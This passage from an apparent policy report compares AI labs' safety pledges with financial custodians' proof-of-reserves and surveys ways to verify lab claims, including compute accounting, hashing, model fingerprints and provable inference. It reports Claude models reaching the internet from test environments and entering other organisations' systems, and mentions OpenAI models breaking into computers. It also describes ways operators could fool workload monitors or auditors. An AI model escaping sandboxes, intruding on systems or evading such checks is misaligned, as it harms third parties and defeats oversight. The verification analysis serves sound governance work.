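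Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed American companies, gave a similar warning in March 2023. PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) said that proof of reserves reports are not audits and "do not provide any meaningful assurance". The staff said the reports probably ignored what the exchange owed, didn't show whether it had borrowed the assets or lent them out the next day, and gave no assurance about internal controls. The criticism about debts is fair for reports that count only assets, but too harsh for a proof with a well-made customer tree. The other objections apply to both.

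### Practice and law in 2026

Several large exchanges now routinely publish proofs of reserves. OKX had published 45 consecutive monthly proofs by July 2026, and Binance, Bybit and Kraken also report regularly, according to Wise (2026), in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years*. Crypto.com still cites its December 2022 report and says it is working with Mazars on further ones, though Mazars suspended its crypto work a week after that report. Crypto.com also still states on its website that it fully backs all customer assets. Customers have only the company's word for this, though the missing proofs don't show that it is false.

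American law has gone further for stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027, requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves for each dollar of coins. CRS's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) lists the permitted reserves, which include cash, insured bank deposits and short-dated Treasury bills. The Act also limits how custodians can commingle those reserves, and puts coin holders ahead of other creditors if an issuer goes bankrupt. It doesn't cover the bitcoins that customers keep on exchanges.

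Every month, an issuer must publish its reserves and the number of coins outstanding, and a registered accounting firm must examine the report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false one, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Issuers with more than $50 billion in coins must also have a full annual audit.

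Stablecoin issuers' debts are easier to verify than their reserves, while the reverse is true for exchanges. An issuer's main debt is the coins in circulation, which anyone can count on a public blockchain, so it is difficult to leave some out. The reserves are mostly bank deposits and government debt, which cryptography can't verify, so somebody has to ask the custodian.

The quality of the monthly examinations is less certain. Johanns (2025) noted in *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?* that the examining firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but that the board had said it had no authority to inspect proof-of-reserves work. Examiners also judge the issuer's statement against criteria the issuer defines, whereas auditors use general accounting rules.

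Bank regulators may get a closer look at issuers' reserves. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and some stablecoin issuers, completed its main rules under the Act in October 2026. The OCC had proposed in June that issuers also send it confidential reserve data every week, according to RegAlert's *OCC Bulletin 2026-24* (2026). Weekly figures would make it harder for an issuer to borrow assets just for the month-end report.

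## What have AI labs pledged, and how far are these pledges like a custodian's?

A stablecoin issuer promises to hold a dollar for every coin it sells, and an accountant can count both. Few of the AI labs' pledges are that easy to check. Since 2023 the leading labs have promised to test their models before release, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. They have a fair record of keeping promises that only required them to do or publish something. They would give up the most by keeping the promise to stop, and by June 2026 four leading labs had weakened or dropped it.

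### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

| When | Pledge | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Eight commitments to the White House | Seven companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 |
| From September 2023 | The labs' own safety frameworks | Anthropic, then OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), Meta and xAI (2025) |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul | Sixteen companies |
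| By June 2026 | Rewritten frameworks with weaker promises to pause | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |

The fullest study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported security flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and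 cancer. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

The commitments applied only to certain models, and the definition of those models changed within two months. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that never overtook GPT-4 had promised very little about its models. The September wording covered models more powerful than the same company's best so far.

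The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework defining the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

Anthropic had already made a similar promise in 2023, when it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's framework, from early 2026, retreated from the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some labs had made pausing depend on what competitors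 did.

Some revisions expanded the pledges. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation by AI models, models with goals their developers didn't intend, and models that only its own staff use. Anthropic added commitments to outside audits. Overall, the frameworks now describe more thoroughly what the labs will look for, but they commit the labs less firmly to acting on what they find.

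In August 2026 the White House invited the labs to discuss how the government would deal with their most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government did not publish the rules. Without them, the public can't check whether a company complies. A coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the government to publish the rules, arguing that Congress needed to see them before writing its own.

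The Accord of 29 September 2026 is public and fills about a page. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.) A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

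Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Because the Accord is voluntary, anyone who oversees it will have to rely on persuasion or on powers that come from outside it.

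### What would show that a lab had kept its promise?

A custodian's main promise is to hold a specific amount of assets, which an outsider can check by counting. AI labs have made few promises of this kind. The best known is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, which it reportedly did not keep. Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 points, none of which specifies an amount.

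Most of the 30 points concern events or activities, such as running a test, publishing a report or setting up a reward scheme. Documents or witnesses can show that these happened, and the labs' record on them is mixed. By the end of 2024, all 16 companies had published something about what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every type of risk on the White House's list, and only they had agreements that let a government body, the US AI Safety Institute, test their models directly. Eight companies had no public reward scheme that met the commitment on reporting security flaws, although such schemes work better when more people know about them.

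A clearer failure is that of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In the Seoul commitments, it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it still had none in mid-2026.

Evidence that a test took place doesn't show that the test was good. Peregrine's overseers repeatedly examined the firm and followed the standard steps, but didn't notice that its founder was forging bank statements. A lab that spends two days on a weak test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons can truthfully report that it ran the test.

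Promises that depend on a judgment are harder to check. If a lab says that a model's risk is low or that its safeguards are adequate, an outsider has to go through the evidence again to check the claim. Even the White House commitments contain some vague promises of this sort, such as protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there. They had no agreed standard for judging whether Meta protected children overall.

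OpenAI provided a more serious example in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. These warnings may seem more convincing in hindsight, since executives at a large company hear many and most come to nothing. But the public had no way of knowing at the time that people inside the company disagreed.

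A promise to pause is about future conduct, so there is nothing to inspect until the danger arises. The lab usually decides whether it has, so it matters a great deal who at the lab makes that decision. The index's reviewers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

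Labs do sometimes hold back models over safety concerns. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new one the day before the Accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The halt is better evidence of restraint than a reassuring statement, because it presumably cost OpenAI money. But the pause that labs once promised went much further, and would have stopped them from developing more dangerous models as well as selling them.

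The Accord contains no promise to pause. Its signatories can easily show that they have appointed an auditor and a board committee. But auditors must judge whether the signatories' internal controls are "robust", as the Accord requires, so much will depend on those auditors.

### How the labs have scored

Wang and colleagues turned their 30 points into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats like an employee who might steal a model. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and settled the rest with the other two.

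The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The later group had more than 15 months to catch up, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories had promised things closer to what they were already doing.

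Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible given the other scores it reports.) Eleven companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they didn't develop models that make either. The other half averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A zero means only that the scorers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but keep its methods secret from thieves. Also, only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything. A company can also earn a point by describing a practice it doesn't follow, because the scorers had only its own publications as evidence. FTX would probably have scored well on a question about safeguarding deposits, since Bankman-Fried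 had described its procedures to the US Senate.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check that relied on companies' own replies. MIT Technology Review wrote to the first seven signatories after a year, and all except Inflection replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and labelling, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. These findings broadly match the later scores.

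The AI Safety Index is broader and covers how well companies manage risk overall. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

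All nine companies did worst on what the index calls existential safety, their plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. None got above a C− in this category. In the previous edition, from December 2025, all eight companies got Ds and Fs for it (Fortune, 2025).

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers have publicly called for the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes this and adds that four companies didn't answer the institute's survey. The reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C+ is therefore the informed opinion of a panel that was already worried about these risks. The reviewers' finding that four labs weakened their promises to pause is more reliable, because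 anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. Outsiders can examine such models more freely, which is an advantage. But they can't learn from a downloaded model what Mistral tested before releasing it, or what the company would do if it found a serious danger.

The next table compares the six companies that signed the Accord.

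| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Place in the 2026 index, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 80% | 1st |
| Google | 77% | 3rd (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | 4th |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 7th |

The two rankings are similar even though the scorers used different methods, which suggests that the differences between companies are real. But both methods favour companies that publish a lot, and neither would catch a lab that secretly broke a promise but described its conduct well.

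### Where the comparison with a custodian holds

AI labs are hard to check for the same reasons that Intrade, Mt. Gox and FTX were. A lab holds most of the evidence about its own models, judges that evidence itself and earns more if its judgement is favourable. Outsiders who want to know more must ask the lab, for example through a survey like the index's, and the lab can decline to answer.

Mt. Gox's customers lost most of their coins because a thief was emptying a wallet that nobody checked against the exchange's records, and Karpelès may not have known how much was missing. A lab with good intentions could similarly overlook a danger because its tests were weak and no outsider could point this out.

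The index's reviewers thought leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their commercial decisions and positions on legislation justified. FTX's campaign for customer protection was much worse, because Bankman-Fried was lying about where the money was. A lab that supports safety in speeches but opposes a particular safety law may think the law is a bad one.

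### Where it breaks down

**There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's risk.** Easton could measure FTX's shortfall by subtracting what was in the bank from what customers were owed, but nobody can check a claim that a model's risk is low this way. Wang's two scorers disagreed on 117 of their 480 questions even though they were only judging published documents. Experts would probably disagree more often about whether a safeguard would stop a determined terrorist.

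Adding up the pledges a lab has kept doesn't solve this. A bank account that holds 83% of what it should has a shortfall of 17%, but OpenAI's score of 83% doesn't mean it is 83% safe. Two of the five points it missed were for a programme to detect insider threats and for evidence that its trust and safety team had enough resources or authority. Either might matter more than several of the points it earned. Without a clear balance, it is also harder to tell a lie from a mistake. After a disaster, a lab could say its judgment had been reasonable given what it knew, and that could well be true.

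**The people at risk are often not customers.** Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. The owners of those systems had no account to close, and some may never have used Claude. FTX's customers, by contrast, had chosen the exchange, could withdraw their money while it was still paying out, and had a legal claim on what was left. Armour and colleagues' study of British firms suggests that reputation may also protect bystanders poorly.

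**AI labs' customers have no equivalent of a withdrawal.** If enough of an exchange's customers take their money out at once, they expose any shortfall. An AI lab's customers test only whether the model writes good code or answers their questions, which it can do very well even if the lab skipped half of its safety tests. A broken pledge can therefore stay hidden until someone leaks it or something goes wrong. Accidents do reveal problems, as the hacking cases of 2026 did, but an accident involving biological weapons could do terrible harm.

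Because labs don't face withdrawals, they have less need than an insolvent exchange to hide bad news. Admitting a shortfall can close an exchange, which gave Karpelès a strong reason to keep quiet in 2011, but a lab can usually admit a safety problem and survive. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, at about the time it halted its rollout. Several labs disclosed the hacking incidents themselves.

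**A lab can openly rewrite its pledge.** A lab that publishes a new framework with a weaker promise deceives nobody. People who relied on the old promise can complain, but most have nothing to withdraw. FTX could also have changed its terms to let Alameda borrow customers' money, but it would have had to tell customers, and many would have withdrawn their money. It had no right to change the terms secretly for money it already held.

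This affects how useful better checking can be. The condition p × V > G compared the gain from secretly breaking a promise with the expected loss from getting caught. But a lab can also rewrite the promise and accept the criticism. Suppose keeping the promise would cost the lab 10 million, getting caught breaking it would cost 50 million, and rewriting it would cost 7 million in lost goodwill.

| Situation | Keep the promise | Break it secretly | Rewrite it openly | Cheapest choice |
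| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak checks (p = 0.1) | 10 | 5 | 7 | Break it secretly |
| Strong audits (p = 0.8) | 10 | 40 | 7 | Rewrite it |
| Strong audits, and rewriting costs 15 | 10 | 40 | 15 | Keep it |

In this example, audits stop the lab from cheating but don't make it keep its promise, because it can rewrite the promise instead. Audits are still worth having, since a government can respond to a dropped promise only if it knows about the change. To make the lab keep its word, somebody would also have to ensure that it loses more by rewriting the promise.

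The limited evidence suggests that a lab loses little by rewriting its pledges. Early in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and it still finished first in the July index. In September, according to Basu, its leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Anthropic may still have lost some staff or goodwill, and investors might even have preferred the weaker promise.

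### Should pledges be flexible and voluntary?

The labs have a reasonable case for being free to change their pledges. AI is developing so quickly that a framework from 2023 would miss some of the dangers that matter in 2026. Google DeepMind had to rewrite its framework to cover manipulation and unintended goals. If every change counted as a broken promise, labs would have a reason to promise as little as possible.

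Wang and colleagues are mostly critical of how the White House commitments worked, but they list some advantages of voluntary measures. Companies can try different methods and see which work best. They can aim to reduce risk rather than just avoid lawsuits, and they can follow one approach in countries with different laws. Pledges can also prepare the way for legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of a future American system. The Accord mentions that it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

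The labs' best argument against pausing alone is that a rival with weaker safeguards may build the same dangerous model a few months later. The careful lab would also have lost money and influence it could have used to improve safety. This was presumably one reason some labs made their promises to pause depend on what other labs did.

Critics reply that such a promise fails when people need it most. Competition will probably be fiercest when models are quickly becoming dangerous, and every lab can then point to another that hasn't stopped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, says that labs now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the index, which finds that labs have weakened their promises to pause and sometimes made them conditional, though a conditional promise does allow the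 kind of release he describes.

Voluntary pledges can also do harm by making people think a problem is under control. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can sign up, change nothing and still appear responsible. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", especially after the hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan, however, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation that would change the race between the labs.

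Pascal's proposal is a good answer to the argument about competition. If competition keeps a lab from pausing alone, that is a reason to adopt a rule that also binds its rivals, rather than rely on each lab's promise. Such a rule looked unlikely in September 2026, at least from the White House. On the day of the Accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

Competition is also a weak excuse for secrecy about promises that a lab says it has kept. Rivals gain hardly any advantage from learning that an outside test took place, who ran it and how long it lasted. Security is a better excuse in the case of model weights, but at least one company had published evidence on each of the three points about weights that Wang and colleagues checked, so others could probably say more than they do. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making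 a commitment, describing what they have done about each part of it and which of those steps they would not have taken without it. If the Accord's signatories did this, the first reports would appear by the end of March 2027.

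## Can claims about models and computing power be verified?

Most of the labs' promises about risk call for judgment, but some of the underlying facts are simpler: which model a lab tested, what the result was and what the lab used its chips for. Outsiders can check these facts in five ways, much like the checks on a broker or an exchange.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
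| Compare the lab's account of its chip use with its cloud provider's bills | How much computing power the lab used | The bills exist, but sorting the use by purpose is difficult |
| Publish a hash of a model or a test result | Nobody has changed it since | Ready |
| Compare statistical signatures | The public is probably using the model that the auditor examined | Works on open models |
| Prove cryptographically which model answered | A particular model produced a particular answer | Prototypes, at roughly 40 to 95 times the normal computing cost |
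| Rerun some of the lab's tests | The reported results are probably genuine | Ready, if the lab gives access |

### Matching chip use to the cloud provider's bills

Many labs rent their chips from cloud companies, which record the hours of use to bill for them. An auditor can ask the cloud company for the total without going through the lab, just as an auditor asks a bank for a client's balance.

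*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes regular reports of this kind to help enforce American export rules. Twice a year, cloud providers would tell the government or an accredited auditor how much computation each customer had used, and support the figures with billing records. The provider would calculate

computation = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

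Running for a day at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations. The provider can count the chips and the seconds from its own logs, but the percentage of peak speed depends on the customer's software. If somebody enters 30% instead of 40%, the report understates the computation by a quarter. Honest figures can differ too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory, so a run that a lab describes as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Chip-hours, which appear on the bill, are safer to compare.

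A computing provider's bill shows how much computing power a lab used, but not what the lab used it for. OpenAI, for example, pledged to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. If it had used 100 million chip-hours, its provider could have confirmed that total, but not that 20 million went to safety. Similarly, a bank knows a firm's balance but not what the firm owes its customers.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a lab could also account for what it uses its computing power for. The lab would log every job with its owner, chips, running time and code or data, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In their example, 64% of computing power goes to research that makes models more capable and 4% to other research. They admit that the boundary between these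 categories is hard to define, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. They would count such work as capability research, so that a lab couldn't relabel it as safety.

Each disclosure would also describe about 30 of the "other" projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If 5% of that computing power actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too easy to cheat if governments used it to enforce a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at around 6% even if labs tried to cheat.

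An auditor also has to make sure that the lab isn't using chips it hasn't disclosed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats this as a separate task from checking the chips the auditor knows about. A lab could rent from a second provider and not mention it, much as a firm could leave a bank account off the list it gives its auditor. Some labs also have no independent provider to ask. Google DeepMind, for example, uses its parent company's data centres, so a confirmation from Google would come from a related party.

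Physical measurements could help where there is no independent provider. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the pattern doesn't match permitted work. In 188 episodes, the chip switched between permitted work and forbidden training to disguise the training. The monitor detected the training every time, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

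The monitor also needs an honest recording of permitted work for comparison. If the operator secretly trains a model while making that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of error. Peregrine's auditor had a similar problem when she let the firm prepare the envelope for her letter to its bank.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated this sort of accounting as moderately feasible within a year. Almost a year and a half later, David (in Somerville), a blogger and self-described non-expert, found in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready. A treaty has to work between rivals who expect each other to cheat, but a cooperative lab could let an auditor compare its job logs with its cloud bills now.

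### Publishing a hash

A lab can commit to a model without revealing its weights by publishing a hash of them. If the lab later gives an auditor the weights, the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. Changing a single number in the model would change the hash, so the lab can't test one model and later hand over another undetected.

The same method works for test results and for plans, such as the score at which the lab will hold a model back. If a result is short, the lab needs to add a random number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches.

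If FTX had published a hash of its ledger at the end of each month, any transaction its head of engineering later backdated to an earlier month would have changed that month's hash. But he could still have entered false transactions under the current date, because a hash doesn't show whether the data are true. A lab could also publish hashes of two different plans and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, the lab would have to register all its hashes in one place and eventually reveal the plan behind each one.

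Hashes are most useful when the lab must commit before it knows what the auditor will look at. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this for data centres. Devices on the network would record what the chips send and receive, the operator would commit to the records, and inspectors would then check a random sample. An operator who wanted to falsify records would have to do so without knowing which ones the inspectors would choose.

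### Is the audited model the one in use?

A hash identifies the model that the lab gave the auditor, but customers never see the weights, so they can't check that they are using the same model. The public might be using a cheaper or less restricted model than the one the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures to detect this.

To check whether the public model is the same as the audited one, an auditor can send both the same prompts many times. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the public one 50%, a hundred tries of each will usually be enough to tell them apart. But two models could give similar answers to thousands of ordinary questions and differ only on nerve agents, so the auditor has to include dangerous topics. A difference may have an innocent explanation, such as extra instructions or filters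 in the public version.

Signatures can also use activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Storing the equivalent data directly would take 262 kilobytes for one small model. Anyone with the same model can recompute the activations and compare them with the signature, which takes less time than producing the answer did. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

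The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems warns that statistical fingerprints can be fooled, although it promotes its own alternative, in which the provider commits to its computation and auditors check it afterwards. TOPLOC's perfect score came from tests of particular kinds of substitution, and someone trying to defeat it might invent others. Checking a secret model would require access that few outsiders have. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to be able to use signatures by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets.

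### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can let someone check which model produced an answer without having access to the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer to show that those weights produced it. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has made public.

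*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it on an ordinary processor takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. It is still much faster than before FlashProve, when proving 1,000 tokens from this model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

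Providers are unlikely to prove every answer if that multiplies their costs by 72, but they could prove a random sample. Suppose a lab publishes a cryptographic commitment to each of the million answers it gives a day, and an outsider then picks one in 1,000 at random for the lab to prove. If each proof costs 80 times as much as the answer itself, this adds 8% to the lab's computing bill. If the lab secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, or 10,000 a day, its chance of going undetected that day would be 0.999^10,000, which is less than one in 20,000. This assumes that an answer from the wrong model always fails the check.

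FlashProve can't yet guarantee that. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports these limits. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the partly random choice of each token that makes a chatbot's answers vary, and it accepts an answer that somebody has cut short.

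Sable does check the whole answer, including the sampling and the point where the answer stops. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge and would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so for now Sable suits only open models.

Both systems prove claims about a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result, but ordinary AI chips round their calculations in ways that vary with the software and the number of requests they handle together. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. With FlashProve, the converted model's most likely next token differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. With Sable, it differs at about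 14%. A lab would have to either serve the converted model to its customers or accept a check that allows for the differences.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by proving that each step of the normal calculation falls within permitted rounding limits. In trials on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of genuine computation, so an honest provider should pass. Song's machine-checked proofs address whether the system would also reject a dishonest provider.

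FlashProve also has machine-checked proofs of its protocol, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the protocol, the paper and the running code match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. This comparison matters because Chalkias and colleagues found implementation errors in several exchanges' proofs of solvency.

A proof could help an audit mainly by letting the evaluator confirm that the lab was serving the model the evaluator had tested. It can't show what the lab was doing with its other models, or which filters the lab had placed around the tested model unless they are part of the computation the proof covers.

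### Rerunning the lab's own tests

An auditor can also repeat some of the tests reported in a lab's system card and check whether the results match, much as an accountant traces a sample of invoices to deliveries.

Suppose a lab reports 50 results, of which 5 are false, and an auditor reruns 10 at random. The first false result escapes if it is among the 40 that the auditor doesn't rerun, which has a probability of 40/50. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 39/49, and so on. The chance of catching at least one is

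1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%

| False results among the 50 | Chance of catching one with 10 reruns | Chance with 20 reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 92% | Over 99% |

Sampling is good at catching widespread false reporting but can easily miss a single false result. To have a 95% chance of catching one false result among the 50, the auditor would need to rerun 48 of them. A lab that lied only once would probably lie about something important, such as whether the model can help make a biological weapon. The auditor should therefore always rerun the most important tests and sample the rest.

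The 69% also holds only if a rerun always exposes a false result. AI models' answers vary between runs, so a small difference in score may be due to chance. If a rerun exposes a false result only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the five falls to about 42%. Some tests are also hard to repeat. An automated quiz might take an afternoon, but a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work with a model's help could take months. An auditor with a limited budget will be tempted to rerun the cheap tests, which would make the sample no longer random.

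Rerunning a lab's tests needs no new cryptography, but the auditor must have the same version of the model, the lab's instructions and settings, and a say in which tests to repeat. If the lab knows in advance which tests will be repeated, it can make sure those results are correct.

### What an audit can leave out

Suppose the lab ran 60 tests and reported only the 50 with reassuring results. Every rerun of a reported test would match, so the auditor could discover the other ten only from a source outside the report, such as the job logs or an employee. An exchange that leaves customers out of its Merkle tree creates the same problem, because everything in the tree is correct.

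An audit may be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the lab as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The clean audit of FTX's American business could mislead people about the whole group in the same way. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this error can happen at an AI lab.

A lab has many models at once, including partly trained copies (checkpoints), versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss a riskier one. The lab can also change the system after the audit without changing the hash of the weights, for instance by giving the model access to a new tool or loosening a filter.

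Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but do the same work when a program breaks it into many innocent-looking steps. A lab may also protect its stored weights less well than its public service, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had approved.

Counting computing power is the most promising way to check whether a lab has left anything out of its claims. Training and running models takes chips, and chips are much easier to count than models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a lab could show that it hasn't trained a forbidden model, by proving what each of its computing jobs was and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar check, in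 which declared uses would ideally add up to 100% of the total computing power. A gap could mean that the lab had been deceptive or that it had lost track of its own work, as Mt. Gox lost track of its coins.

Proofs of individual answers can't replace this count. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checks on declared work need additional measures for undeclared computation. The count also has limits. If a lab with 100,000 chips can account for its use only to within 6%, up to 6,000 chips could be doing unreported work. They couldn't train the largest models but could run an existing one without its safeguards. If the lab skips a safety test or switches off a filter, it uses less computing power, so there is no unexplained use to find.

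### What no proof reaches

A model can be dangerous even if all five checks succeed. An auditor can confirm a model's score on a biology quiz by rerunning it, but the quiz may be a poor measure of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. If the questions were in the model's training data, a high score might also reflect memory more than skill. Brundage and colleagues mention both problems with standard tests.

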